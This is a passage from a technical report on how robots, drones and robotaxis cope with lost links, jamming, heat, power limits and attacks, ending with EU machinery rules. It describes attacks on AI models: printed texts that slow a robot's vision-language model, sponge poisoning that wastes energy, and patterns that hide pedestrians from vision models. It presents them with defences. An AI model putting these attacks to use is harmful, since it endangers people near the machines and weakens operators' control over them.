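Waymo's driverless taxis use a split design in which they drive themselves but can ask a person for help. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and many traffic signals stopped working.

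Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that the software sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed some answers. Videos showed cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

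A little after 7 p.m., about six hours into the power cut, Waymo announced that it had suspended its service, according to Mission Local (2025). The company told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. By Sunday afternoon they were on the roads again.

Waymo's account describes an overloaded help line rather than a broken connection, but a car waiting for help in an intersection is stuck in both cases. Waymo gives no waiting times, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

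Answering help requests in order may not clear the road. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Someone has to move the blocking car first, which is difficult if the help system treats each car as independent. An outsider could cause a similar jam without interfering with the radio link, since anything that makes many cars request help at once would fill the same queue.

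Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the December jam with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update moved some of the decision from a person to the car. Waymo's account contains no data on how often the human checks had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge how much protection was lost.

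### Stop, hover, land, return or continue

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but a car that stops to wait for an answer does so in a bad place. Drones have more options, but none is right everywhere. Suppose a hospital is sending blood samples by drone to a laboratory 6 kilometres away when the control link fails.

| Fallback | Right choice | Dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the motors | The drone is on the launch pad and a nurse is reaching for the parcel | It is 20 metres above a street |
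| Hover | A building has blocked the signal for a few seconds | The battery is almost empty |
| Land at once | It is over an empty field | It is over a motorway |
| Return | It has just taken off and the way back is clear | A headwind will drain the battery before it gets home |
| Continue the task | It is nearly at the laboratory, where the landing pad is clear | The operator was about to cancel because a rescue helicopter is landing there |

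Wind can make returning the worst option when the link fails. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second through the air, its battery lasts 20 minutes, and it sets out with a wind of 6 metres per second behind it. It covers the ground at 16 metres per second on the way out but only 4 on the way back. If the link fails after five minutes, the drone is 4.8 kilometres from the hospital and needs 20 minutes to return, but has only 15 minutes of battery left. It would come down 1.2 kilometres short. It would have had to turn round within the first four minutes to get back. The laboratory is 1.2 kilometres ahead, and the drone could reach it in 75 seconds.

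The hospital therefore needs a list of fallbacks with a condition for each. The drone might hover for ten seconds in case the signal comes back, return if the battery and wind allow, and otherwise fly to the nearest pre-checked landing place. It should stop its motors only on the ground. Each rule is easy to predict, but the operator has to test the list as a whole, including what happens when the wind changes halfway back.

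Most of the list also assumes that the drone can reliably determine its position. Jamming satellite navigation along with the control link prevents the drone from flying back, and a drone that hovers without a position fix may drift with the wind. A downward-facing camera helps it hold still over ground with visible detail, but not over snow or water.

### When the jammer knows the fallback

Operators need to know in advance what a device will do when it loses its connection, so manufacturers describe this in manuals, which outsiders can also read. In the Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret describes how his unit uses this kind of knowledge. When jammed, some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, then come forward again when the jamming stops. By switching the jammer on and off,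 the soldiers can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

Because the drone's response to a lost link is fixed, a jammer can trigger that response at a chosen moment, even without controlling the drone in the ordinary sense. If the hospital's drone always lands when it loses the link, a thief can decide roughly where the parcel comes down. If it always returns, anyone who jams the link can stop deliveries, and in a war an enemy can follow the drone back to its operator. If it always continues, jamming can't divert it, but it stops the operator from calling it off.

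A rule against switching back too soon would prevent the circling. The drone could resume its task only after the signal had been steady for a minute, like the Simplex controllers that wait for a stable state, or it could go home for good after a second interruption. With the second option, though, two short bursts of jamming would end the mission.

The operator could instead let the drone choose among several tested landing places, using a secret random number as the supply robot did with its routes. An outsider could still force a landing but couldn't choose the place. Keeping the whole fallback secret is a weaker protection, since anyone can jam one drone and watch what it does, and the secrecy also prevents police and people on the ground from knowing what to expect. Before choosing a fallback, an operator should ask whether it would be acceptable for a stranger to trigger it at any moment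 of the flight.

### Cables and on-board guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have tried to make the links to their drones harder to cut, and then to rely on them less. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes how jammers shrank during 2023 from truck-mounted systems to portable devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms. Small drones piloted by radio faced jamming almost everywhere.

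One answer was to replace the radio with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the enemy has no radio signal to detect. Ukrainians experimented with these drones from 2022 but had trouble producing them in quantity. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that Russia first used them on a large scale in August 2024, in the Kursk region, and that Ukraine has since approved more than 80 designs of its own. Kostiuk and colleagues give typical ranges of 10 to 25 kilometres for the Russian drones, with some reports of 50 or more. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control.

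Fibre-optic cable also ties the Russian and Ukrainian armies to the same suppliers, most of them Chinese. UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material*, relaying a Financial Times report from November 2026, says good fibre had risen from about $4 per kilometre in the spring to nearly $30. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool went from around $300 to $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. The two sets of prices differ somewhat, but either increase is enough to change which drones an army can afford. Some Ukrainian manufacturers are considering returning to wireless control, through the satellite internet service Starlink.

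Starlink has its own weakness, which is that a single company decides where its terminals work and how much data they carry. Ukraine had as many as 200,000 terminals by October 2025, so its army, like the pin owners, depends on one company. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine has tested a European alternative, OneWeb, but its terminals are bulkier and its network can't yet carry the traffic of so many drone teams. They see more promise in combining several kinds of connection with software designed to handle interruptions.

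The other answer was on-board guidance, in which a pilot selects the target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, says that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

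These figures come from a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial, and they count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30% to 50% of the time without the software, so much of the gain probably comes from helping weaker pilots. Few drones had the software at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

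Ground robots have benefited less. Kostiuk and colleagues call reliable communication the central constraint on these robots, and most still need a person to steer them or take over often. The fighting keeps changing the terrain, so training a model to drive on it is slow and expensive.

### Does autonomy reduce exposure or remove a safeguard?

The argument for more autonomy is that a jammer can block only the decisions that need a link. A drone that steers itself for the last stretch gives a jammer less to disrupt, as does one that navigates without satellite signals. The Kyiv Independent describes a recent Russian long-range drone that can navigate this way by comparing the ground below with stored images.

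A drone that loses its link also loses contact with somebody who might notice a mistake. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres on its own. An error on the way may endanger friendly forces or civilians. Over that distance, a heading that is wrong by one degree puts the drone about 3.5 kilometres off course. Another analyst in the same article, Oleksii Hetman, adds that the software matches camera images to stored examples and doesn't understand a situation as an operator does.

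More autonomy can also protect a device from one kind of interference while exposing it to another. For example, a drone that ignores satellite signals and navigates by camera can be misled by patterns and signs.

The effect of losing a human operator depends on whether that person could have noticed and corrected an error in time. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in some drone links. With that delay, a pilot can't correct a steering mistake in the last second of a flight, so little is lost when software takes over at that point. During an hour-long flight, a pilot has time to notice that the drone is over the wrong town, so cutting the link removes a safeguard. In San Francisco, people were available and the link worked, but a human check that comes after a long wait in an intersection does more harm than good.

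The device should make urgent decisions itself, such as how to balance, avoid obstacles and land. A person should make the decisions that can wait and that nobody can reverse. If the link is down, the device has to leave those decisions unmade. A hospital robot that can't reach the staff database should keep its drawer locked, even if that delays a patient's medicine, and the hospital should have another way to open the drawer.

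This division is hardest to maintain in weapons, because jamming is most likely when somebody has to approve an attack. CSIS and Kostiuk and colleagues both report that people in Ukraine still make the decision to attack. But an approval becomes less reliable with time. If the link fails five seconds before a drone reaches the truck its pilot selected, the scene probably won't change much in that time. If it fails ten minutes before, a bus full of civilians may have stopped beside the truck by the time the drone arrives. This is a strong practical reason for the Pentagon directive's limits on time and area. UNN's expert describes a looser arrangement, in which the operator approves only an area and guides the drone there, and the software then finds and picks the target.

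### Remote stops and updates

A remote stop halts a misbehaving machine that nobody can reach, and a remote update can then correct the fault. Waymo used something like both in December, when it told its cars to pull over and then changed their software. But outsiders can attack a machine through the same channel. Secret told The Kyiv Independent that his unit sent Russian drones false commands while pretending to be their operator. For a time, it exploited a reconnect command that made the drones disconnect from their real controller, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground.

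Digital signatures can prevent that kind of impersonation. A remote stop for the delivery robot could work as follows:

1. The operator's server writes a message containing the robot's identity, the command and a number one higher than in the last message.
2. The server signs the message with a private key.
3. The robot checks the signature, its own identity and the number. It ignores the message if any of them is wrong.
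4. If everything is correct, the robot begins the fallback that suits its situation and sends back a signed confirmation.

The number prevents an outsider from replaying an old command, much as the random number does in attestation. Unlike a time stamp, it doesn't depend on the robot's clock. The confirmation is also important, because an operator who doesn't receive it should assume that the robot is still moving.

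A signature proves only which key signed the message, so the operator must also decide who gets to use the key. A shift supervisor should be able to stop one robot quickly and easily. Stopping a whole fleet, restarting it or changing its software should require two people, so that one stolen password isn't enough. The operator can send an update to a few robots first to limit the damage if it is faulty or malicious.

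Police and fire crews also have a good claim to a stop command, because a stalled robot can block an ambulance. But Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and if they all shared one secret code, somebody would soon leak it. A direct line to the operator is slower but easier to protect, as long as it doesn't lead to the same overloaded queue.

Cryptographic signatures don't help if an outsider blocks the message, so designers still have to choose what a robot does when it receives nothing. If the robot keeps going until it receives a stop command, it can't receive that command while someone jams its connection. Designers can instead make it move only while it receives regular permission to continue, but then anyone with a jammer can stop it.

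Designers can at least keep a robot from stopping at every brief fault. Suppose the robot expects a signed permission every second, and one in a hundred is lost at random. If it stops after three losses in a row, chance will stop it about once in 12 days of continuous work. Waiting for five reduces that to about once in 300 years, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second then travels 10 metres after a real failure instead of 6. Actual losses come in clusters, for example whenever the robot enters a lift, so the operator should measure them on site before choosing how many to allow.

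What a device should do when its connection fails depends on whether stopping unnecessarily or continuing wrongly would do more damage. For a slow robot on a pavement, an unnecessary stop is usually just a nuisance, so the robot should need permission to continue. A drone can't simply stop, so it should begin working through a list of fallbacks when permission is missing. An armed drone that loses contact before anyone has approved a target should not attack, even though someone could then protect the target by jamming the connection.

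The same choice arises when a robot can't get updates, but over weeks instead of seconds. An outsider who blocks updates keeps a known flaw from being fixed. A manufacturer could make the robot refuse to start without the latest version, but then a jammer, a failed server or a bankruptcy would stop it as effectively as a stop command. The robot could instead warn the operator and keep working on the old software for a fixed period, then continue at reduced speed. The operator should be able to install updates by cable and extend that period without the manufacturer's help.

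## What does protection cost in size, weight and power?

The separate chips, spare sensors, tamper batteries and on-board models described so far have to fit inside the device and run on its power. A robot arm plugged into a factory wall can spare the power, but a drone also has to lift the added weight.

The table shows how much energy some devices carry and how much power their computers draw. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. The figures for the phone and the Raspberry Pi come from *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), those for the Jetson from *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), and those for the drone and the vehicle from *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024). The phone's battery size is calculated from the 7% of its charge that 20 long answers used, and the drone's from its energy per flight and flights per charge.

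| Device | Battery | Power for computing | What the computer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone | About 19 Wh | 1.5 W, screen off | Language model with 1.5 billion weights |
| Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, with a Hailo-10H AI chip | External | 1.9 W, whole system | The same model |
| Nvidia Jetson, a small computer often used in robots | External | 13.5–14.4 W | Vision-language model |
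| Small camera drone | About 94 Wh | 15 W | Mapping, planning and control programs |
| Small self-driving vehicle | 6,000 Wh | 175 W | Detection, planning and control programs |

Models for robots vary far more in size than these devices do. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as small as Octo, which has 27 million weights, alongside OpenVLA, which has 6.9 billion. At one byte per weight, OpenVLA would fill most of an iPhone 16 Pro's 8 gigabytes of memory.

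The effect of extra computing on a device's total energy use depends on the share its computer already uses. The drone uses about 560 watts in flight, so its computer accounts for under 3%. The vehicle's computer accounts for 23%. Xie and colleagues cite a study of four-legged robots in which the computer accounted for over half.

For the Army's tunnel robot from 2000, Bruch and colleagues used two 126 watt-hour battery packs, one for the motors and lights and one for the other electronics. The robot ran for two to three hours, so it drew roughly 100 watts on average. Adding a computer that drew 14 watts would have shortened a two-and-a-half-hour mission by about 20 minutes. A bigger battery could have made up the difference, but the designers were already struggling to keep the robot light enough for two soldiers to carry.

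### Three computers, or one computer working twice

Radiation and temperature changes occasionally flip a bit inside a processor. Most flips do no harm, but one in a motor command could turn braking into acceleration. Wan and colleagues compared several protections against such errors, using open-source driving software and a drone simulator. They injected random bit flips but did not test attacks.

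One protection is to run the same work on three identical computers and use the majority result. Another is to run the software twice on one computer and compare the results. Checkpointing saves the system's state at intervals so it can return to a good state after an error.

| Protection | Vehicle: driving time | Vehicle: errors that reach the output | Drone: flights per charge | Drone: failed flights |
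|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.74 hours | 46.5% | 5.62 | 12.2% |
| Three computers | 5.59 hours | 0% | 5.34 | 0% |
| Software runs twice | 6.62 hours | 11.7% | 4.31 | 3.0% |
| Checkpointing | 6.42 hours | 0% | 3.49 | 0% |
| Selective protection | 7.67 hours | 0% | 5.58 | 0% |

The driving times follow from the vehicle's power use. It uses 600 watts to move and 175 for autonomous driving, so 6,000 watt-hours last 7.74 hours. With three computers, autonomous driving uses 473 watts, and the driving time falls by 28% to 5.59 hours. The 175 watts don't fully triple because Wan and colleagues copied only the main processors, which implies that the parts they didn't copy use 26 of those watts.

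On the drone, running the software twice reduces endurance much more than tripling the computer does. Wan and colleagues report that tripling the computer reduces endurance by 3.8%, although their flight counts fall from 5.62 to 5.34, a drop of 5%. Running the software twice reduces endurance by 23.3%.

This reversal happens because the drone spends nearly all its energy staying in the air. It detects obstacles only within 4.5 metres, so it has to fly more slowly if its computer takes longer to react. Running everything twice raises the delay from 0.87 to 1.92 seconds and lowers the average speed from 2.79 to 2.14 metres per second. A flight of 300 metres then takes 140 seconds instead of 108, and the extra half minute in the air uses 18 kilojoules. Two more computers add 30 watts and some weight but barely slow the drone, so they increase energy use by only about 3 kilojoules per flight.

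The comparison slightly favours the vehicle over the drone, because Wan and colleagues let the vehicle keep its speed. Running its software twice increases the distance it needs to avoid an obstacle from 5 metres to 6.05. To keep that distance at 5 metres, the stopping-distance formula suggests that the vehicle would have to slow from 5.6 to about 5 metres per second, and it would get less done in each of its 6.62 hours.

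The drone result may also not apply to much smaller drones. Wan and colleagues point out that the smaller the drone, the more each added gram reduces its safe speed. Two spare computers that barely affect a large quadcopter could make a palm-sized one too heavy to fly.

### Copying only the fragile parts

Errors do much more damage in the programs that plan and steer than in those that process camera images and work out the vehicle's position. One wrong pixel among millions usually has no effect on the result, but the planning and steering programs handle only a few numbers, each of which matters. In one steering program, which runs in less than a tenth of a millisecond, 80.2% of the injected errors affected the vehicle's final output.

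The fragile programs are therefore also the ones that need few resources to duplicate, and Wan and colleagues based a selective protection scheme on this. It runs planning and control on duplicate hardware with lightweight checkpointing. For the computationally heavy vision and positioning programs, it uses a software check that compares each output with recent ones and flags sudden jumps.

The scheme shortens the vehicle's 7.74-hour endurance by four minutes and the drone's by less than 1%. No injected error got past it in either case, but this doesn't guarantee that none ever will. The tests covered random bit flips in the processor and assumed that memory had its own error correction.

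Using the software check everywhere would have been simpler, but it only halved the vehicle's errors. In the steering programs, over 94% of the remaining failures were false alarms. When a command really did change suddenly, the check could replace it with an average of earlier commands, which is worse than having no protection if the sudden change is an emergency stop.

Robots that run on a vision-language-action model (VLA) may not divide so neatly into modules. In the University of Rochester's *How to design autonomous machines that are more reliable and less costly*, Yuhao Zhu, one of Wan's co-authors, says of building a driving system as one giant neural network, "It makes the common case better but the worst case worse." When such a network fails, engineers can't trace the failure to one module. A VLA has no small planning program to duplicate, but its operator can still duplicate the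 motor controller and the runtime monitor, which are small and sit between the network and the motors.

### Why identical copies don't stop an attacker

Three computers that vote on each result can correct a random error because it usually affects only one of them. An attacker's input reaches all three, so voting doesn't remove it. In the same way, one transmitter can spoof three satellite receivers on the same roof.

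If somebody holds up a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the robot's vision model, three copies of the model will process the same image in the same way and all miss the pedestrian, so a vote among them won't catch the error. The copies also share any software flaw, so a message that takes over one computer will take over the other two. Tripling the vehicle's computer would reduce its driving time by more than two hours and give almost no protection against either attack.

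The University of Rochester's article mentions attacks as one reason protection is needed, and the paper lists them as a source of errors. So a reader could easily conclude that the 0% in the table covers attacks.

Copies that differ from one another would help more, although some attacks fool several different models. A manufacturer could run two models from different developers, but it would have to pay for both, fit both in memory and decide what to do when they disagree. Even two good models may choose different movements. If one steers left round a crate and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the robot into the crate.

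A runtime monitor with its own distance sensor differs from the main computer and adds relatively little size, weight and power demand, because it only has to detect when something is too close. If a small device can carry and power one extra computer, a simple monitor is a better defence against attackers than a second copy of the main computer.

### Running a chip at too low a voltage

Designers can also save energy by accepting some errors. A chip's power use rises with the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 volts saves about 31%. But this also slows the circuits, so some results aren't ready when the chip reads them. The leading digits are affected most because they are computed last, as when adding 1 to 9,999 by hand, so the errors are often large.

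Xie and colleagues simulated bit errors in software that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model with 7.9 billion weights plans the task, and a much smaller network chooses each action. The planner began to fail when about two bits in 100 million were wrong, while the smaller network worked until about one in 10,000 was wrong. A bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions, but the software can correct one bad action with the next.

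They combined three techniques:

- Circuits at the chip's output replace any impossibly large result with zero. This doesn't recover the right answer, but a neural network tolerates a missing value much better than an enormous one.
- Before installation, a mathematical rotation of the planner's weights spreads unusually large values more evenly, so that a single error distorts the rest less.
- A tiny extra network estimates how much the next action matters. The chip lowers its voltage while the character wanders about looking for trees and raises it when the character starts chopping one.

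At 0.75 volts with no protection, almost every task failed. Zeroing the impossible values restored 71% of the normal success rate, and adding the rotation brought it to 97%. With all three techniques, and voltages chosen so that success rates didn't fall, the chip used an average of 40.6% less energy for computing across eight tasks. When memory is included, the energy savings were between 29.5% and 37.3%, depending on the model.

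Xie and colleagues estimate that a robot's battery would last 15% to 30% longer. This is plausible for a robot whose computer uses half the robot's power. Cutting the computer's power use by a third would cut the robot's total by a sixth, so the battery would last 20% longer. On Wan and colleagues' drone, the same cut would save 5 watts out of 560, or less than 1%, which is too little to justify giving up reliability.

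Xie and colleagues and Wan and colleagues found different parts to be fragile. In the vehicle, the fragile parts were the last programs before the motors, while in Minecraft the part that chooses each action was sturdy. The systems differ, and so do the consequences of a mistake. A Minecraft character that swings its axe at the wrong block can swing again, but a robot arm may not get the chance to correct a wrong movement beside a person. The technique also saved energy on OpenVLA and other robot models, again in simulation, so a manufacturer would need to test it on a physical robot before lowering the voltage in any machine that moves.

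Security functions should stay at full voltage. A neural network can tolerate a wrong bit, but one wrong bit while computing a hash changes the result completely, and the robot would then reject its own genuine software.

### What encryption and tamper sensors use

Many robots use ROS 2, a common set of robot software, to pass messages between their programs. ROS 2 can encrypt the messages and check who sent them, and researchers have been measuring how this affects performance since at least 2018 (Kim, *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*). *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) reports an average delay of 72 milliseconds without security. Turning security on noticeably increased the delay and reduced data throughput, but barely changed processor load.

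Encryption adds proportionally more overhead to small messages. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested the same kind of messaging on hospital monitors and found that encryption adds a fixed overhead to each message, however short. The increase was marked for 32-byte messages, and a robot's joints send many messages of about that size. If securing each message takes 0.1 milliseconds and the joints send 1,000 a second, the work would take up a tenth of one processor core. Packing ten readings into each message would reduce that to a hundredth, but the oldest reading in each message would arrive late, which is bad for a robot that has to keep its balance.

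Some operators add a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel for all of a machine's traffic. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compared three ways of protecting ROS 2 (its built-in security, a VPN, and both together) over a million messages, and warns that using both takes the most computing power and adds the most delay. A robot whose messages stay inside its body probably doesn't need both.

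Checking signatures lengthens start-up but doesn't use energy all day, and the delay grows with the size of the file. If a processor can hash 500 megabytes a second, OpenVLA at one byte per weight takes 14 seconds, while a controller with 61 million weights takes about an eighth of a second. A drone that restarts in flight can't wait 14 seconds, but it can be designed to check and start the small flight controller immediately, then check the large model while it hovers. Attestation adds one signature and a short message each time the device connects, so the extra work is significant only for a device that reconnects constantly.

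Protection that never switches off is a bigger problem for a small battery. *Empowering IoT Security* (2026) measured the power used by an intrusion detector on an ESP32, a cheap chip common in household devices. The chip drew 0.355 watts most of the time and up to 0.930 watts when it ran its detection model. The detector monitors network traffic rather than the device's case, but these figures give an idea of how much power constant monitoring uses.

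At 0.355 watts, the detector would use 8.5 watt-hours a day, or nearly half the phone's battery. It would use less than a thousandth of the drone's battery during the drone's ten minutes in the air. But if it also ran while the drone was in storage, it would empty the battery in 11 days.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that detects intrusion from changes in how radio waves travel inside a computer's case. If its power fails even briefly, the system must assume that someone has broken in, because it could not detect an intrusion during the outage. A military drone protected this way may therefore erase its cryptographic keys if its battery runs out.

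*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a mesh that doesn't need constant power. The encryption key comes from tiny electrical differences in the mesh. Cutting the mesh changes those differences and destroys the key, even if the power is off. The difficulty is making the mesh respond to drilling but not to a drop in temperature.

### When the processor gets hot

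A processor slows down when it gets too hot, to prevent damage. Small devices heat up sooner because they have little metal to absorb heat and often no fan, and a phone also has to stay cool enough to hold.

Tummalapalli and colleagues asked a language model on several devices for the same long essay 20 times, with a second's pause between essays. The iPhone 16 Pro slowed from 40.5 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one) to 23.7. Its essays were all 819 tokens long but took from 20 to 35 seconds each. The Galaxy S24 Ultra, with settings chosen to keep it cool, lost about 15% of its speed. The Raspberry Pi with the Hailo chip was the slowest device, at 6.9 tokens a second, but by far the most predictable, with each of its 19 counted runs taking between 81.5 and 81.6 seconds.

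Short tests, such as a ten-minute demonstration in an air-conditioned showroom, can miss slowdowns caused by heat. In *Seeing at the Edge*, a Raspberry Pi running its model on the ordinary processor worked normally for 14 to 17 minutes, then slowed by about 24%. With a separate AI chip, it stayed about 30 degrees cooler and kept its speed. In *ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026), a more powerful Jetson in a 48 °C chamber had its first lasting slowdown after 22 minutes. Later in the 150-minute run, it took 2.43 times as long as usual to begin an answer, and it recovered its full speed only after a restart.

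When heat slows a moving robot's model, the robot travels further before it reacts. Suppose the delivery robot's vision model takes half a second to recognise a pedestrian when cool. If it slows down as much as the Jetson's answers did, it takes 1.2 seconds, and at 2 metres per second the robot travels an extra 1.4 metres before it reacts. This figure is only an illustration, because Lu and colleagues tested a language model rather than a robot. But *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, also describes how heat can lead to late commands, and the LIBERO-RIG tests showed that some VLAs tolerate changes in timing badly.

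Heat can also slow the runtime monitor, the program meant to catch such problems. The Jetson's processors share one heat sink. When Lu and colleagues loaded only the graphics processor, the main processor warmed by 0.86 degrees for every degree the graphics processor did. A monitor on the main processor may therefore slow down when the VLA heats the graphics processor, even if the monitor's own workload hasn't changed. This is another reason to give the monitor its own chip and to mount that chip where the VLA's heat won't reach it.

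Lu and colleagues propose software that predicts how much heat upcoming work will produce and adjusts the chip's speed before it overheats. In a chamber at 65 °C, this shortened the wait for an answer by about 41% compared with the standard software. A simpler option is to run the chip more slowly from the start. One setting they tested produced each token 17% more slowly but took more than twice as long to reach the temperature where throttling begins. Most operators would be better off with a robot that is always slightly slow than with one that slows down during use.

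### What compression changes

Developers shrink a model mainly by storing its weights less precisely. OpenVLA needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 7 at 8 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. If one unusually large weight stretches the scale to run from −8 to 7 in steps of 1, the same weight becomes 0. Developers therefore often give each small group of weights its own scale.

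Xie and colleagues injected errors into 8-bit and 4-bit versions of their Minecraft planner. With their protections on, the 8-bit version succeeded in 85.6% to 91.5% of attempts at one task, depending on the error rate, and the 4-bit version in 87.7% to 91.0%. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 4-bit version's coarser rounding makes the planner slightly worse to begin with but also leaves less room for errors that the protection can't detect, and that these two effects may cancel out.

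The two versions can have similar success rates but fail at different tasks. If each succeeds at 90 out of 100 tasks, they might fail at the same ten, or they might have no failures in common, in which case their results differ on 20 tasks. An operator who has learned that the robot struggles with glossy packaging needs to find out whether the compressed version still does, and whether it has any new weaknesses.

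The essay test shows how much a model's behaviour can change between devices. Every device ran a 4-bit version of the same model and always chose the most probable next token, yet the essay had 564 tokens on the Raspberry Pi and 1,789 on a laptop. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the programs split and present text, and the compression formats also differed. The length hardly varied between runs on the same device. An operator should therefore test the exact version that the device will run, on that device, instead of relying on results from the developer's computer.

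### Inputs that waste energy

An outsider can exploit a device's tight energy budget by giving it input that takes a lot of computation to process. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, wrote texts that prompt a robot's vision-language model to reason at great length. They chose the texts without access to the target model's internals. The model took up to 4.74 times as long to answer when such a text was printed and placed in view of the camera.

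Han and colleagues measured time rather than energy, but if the processor draws constant power, energy use rises by the same factor as time. The phone in the table could produce about 960 answers of 500 tokens on a full battery, ignoring the time it takes to read the questions. At 4.74 times the energy per answer, it could produce about 200.

A drone that hovers while its model decides where to go would use far more energy staying in the air than computing. If a sign lengthened a decision from two seconds to 9.5, the extra time would take about 4.2 kilojoules at 560 watts, of which the computer would use only 0.1. That is 1.2% of the battery, so ten such signs along the route would drain about an eighth of it.

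An attacker can also make the model itself waste energy. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a model trained on corrupted data can produce fewer zeros to skip. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) tested this on phones. The attack had little effect on an older processor with less advanced AI hardware, probably because that processor saved less energy to begin with. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, cites other work in which such attacks drained people's phone batteries.

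Ordinary tests may miss this kind of attack because the answers can still be right. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting how much work the model does instead of trying to recognise every malicious input. For example, a robot's language model could be forced to stop after 200 tokens. The operator then knows the longest possible delay in advance, which is useful even if nobody attacks.

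The limit has to come before the step that takes the most computation. Many vision programs first propose many possible objects, then compare them with one another to remove duplicates. In the worst case, 100 candidates need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 need 499,500. An attacker can use a pattern that produces hundreds of false candidates. Reporting only the best 50 objects at the end doesn't reduce the work, because the program has already made the comparisons. Limiting the candidates to 200 before the comparisons start keeps the number of comparisons below 20,000, but in a dense crowd the robot might then discard a real person. False candidates with high scores could also push real ones out.

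According to Gu and colleagues, whether a slow answer does harm depends on how much spare time the system has, whether delays pile up, and what the system does when an answer is late. If the delivery robot brakes using a separate distance sensor, a sign that slows its language model only delays the robot. If the robot stops whenever the model runs out of time, anyone who can print such a sign can stop it. If it carries on with its last command while it waits, the sign can cause a collision even if the model never gives a wrong answer.

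## What do laws and standards require, and how is compliance tested?

Protection costs money, so a manufacturer may leave it out unless a buyer or a law requires it. Most civilian operators depend on the law, and the European Union has some of the most detailed rules for their devices. These rules apply to whatever a company sells in the EU, including robots from China or the United States.

### What the EU will require of robots

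Robots entering the European Union (EU) market from January 20, 2027 must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It covers machines with a drive system and at least one moving part, so it applies to humanoid robots. It excludes phones, which count as information technology equipment, and machines specially designed for the military or police. An ordinary robot dog that a police force buys must still comply. For drones, EU aviation law applies instead to the hazards it already covers.

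The regulation also excludes most household appliances. A company that sells a humanoid only for housework could argue that this exclusion applies. If it did, the same robot would face stricter machinery rules in a warehouse than in a home.

Several of the safety requirements concern outsiders, lost connections and predictability:

- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it has installed, and must collect evidence of changes to it.
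- Control systems must, where the risks call for it, withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard.
- Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly, and it must still obey a stop command that somebody has already given.
- A machine that learns and works with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, it must also tell people "what it is going to do and why", which brings something like Dragan's idea of legibility into law.

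The exoskeleton that accepted unsigned updates would have trouble meeting the first requirement. A displayed version number would help owners of a Unitree G1, but only if the manufacturer publishes which versions are safe. These requirements cover health and safety, so a flaw that only lets a stranger watch through the camera falls largely under other laws.

The Machinery Regulation also requires the control system to keep a log of interventions and of each new version of its safety software for five years after the upload. For learned systems, it must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. These records are meant only to prove compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for its request, so a warehouse that wants to investigate its own accidents should make sure its purchase contract gives it access to the data.

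### A robot that falls when it stops

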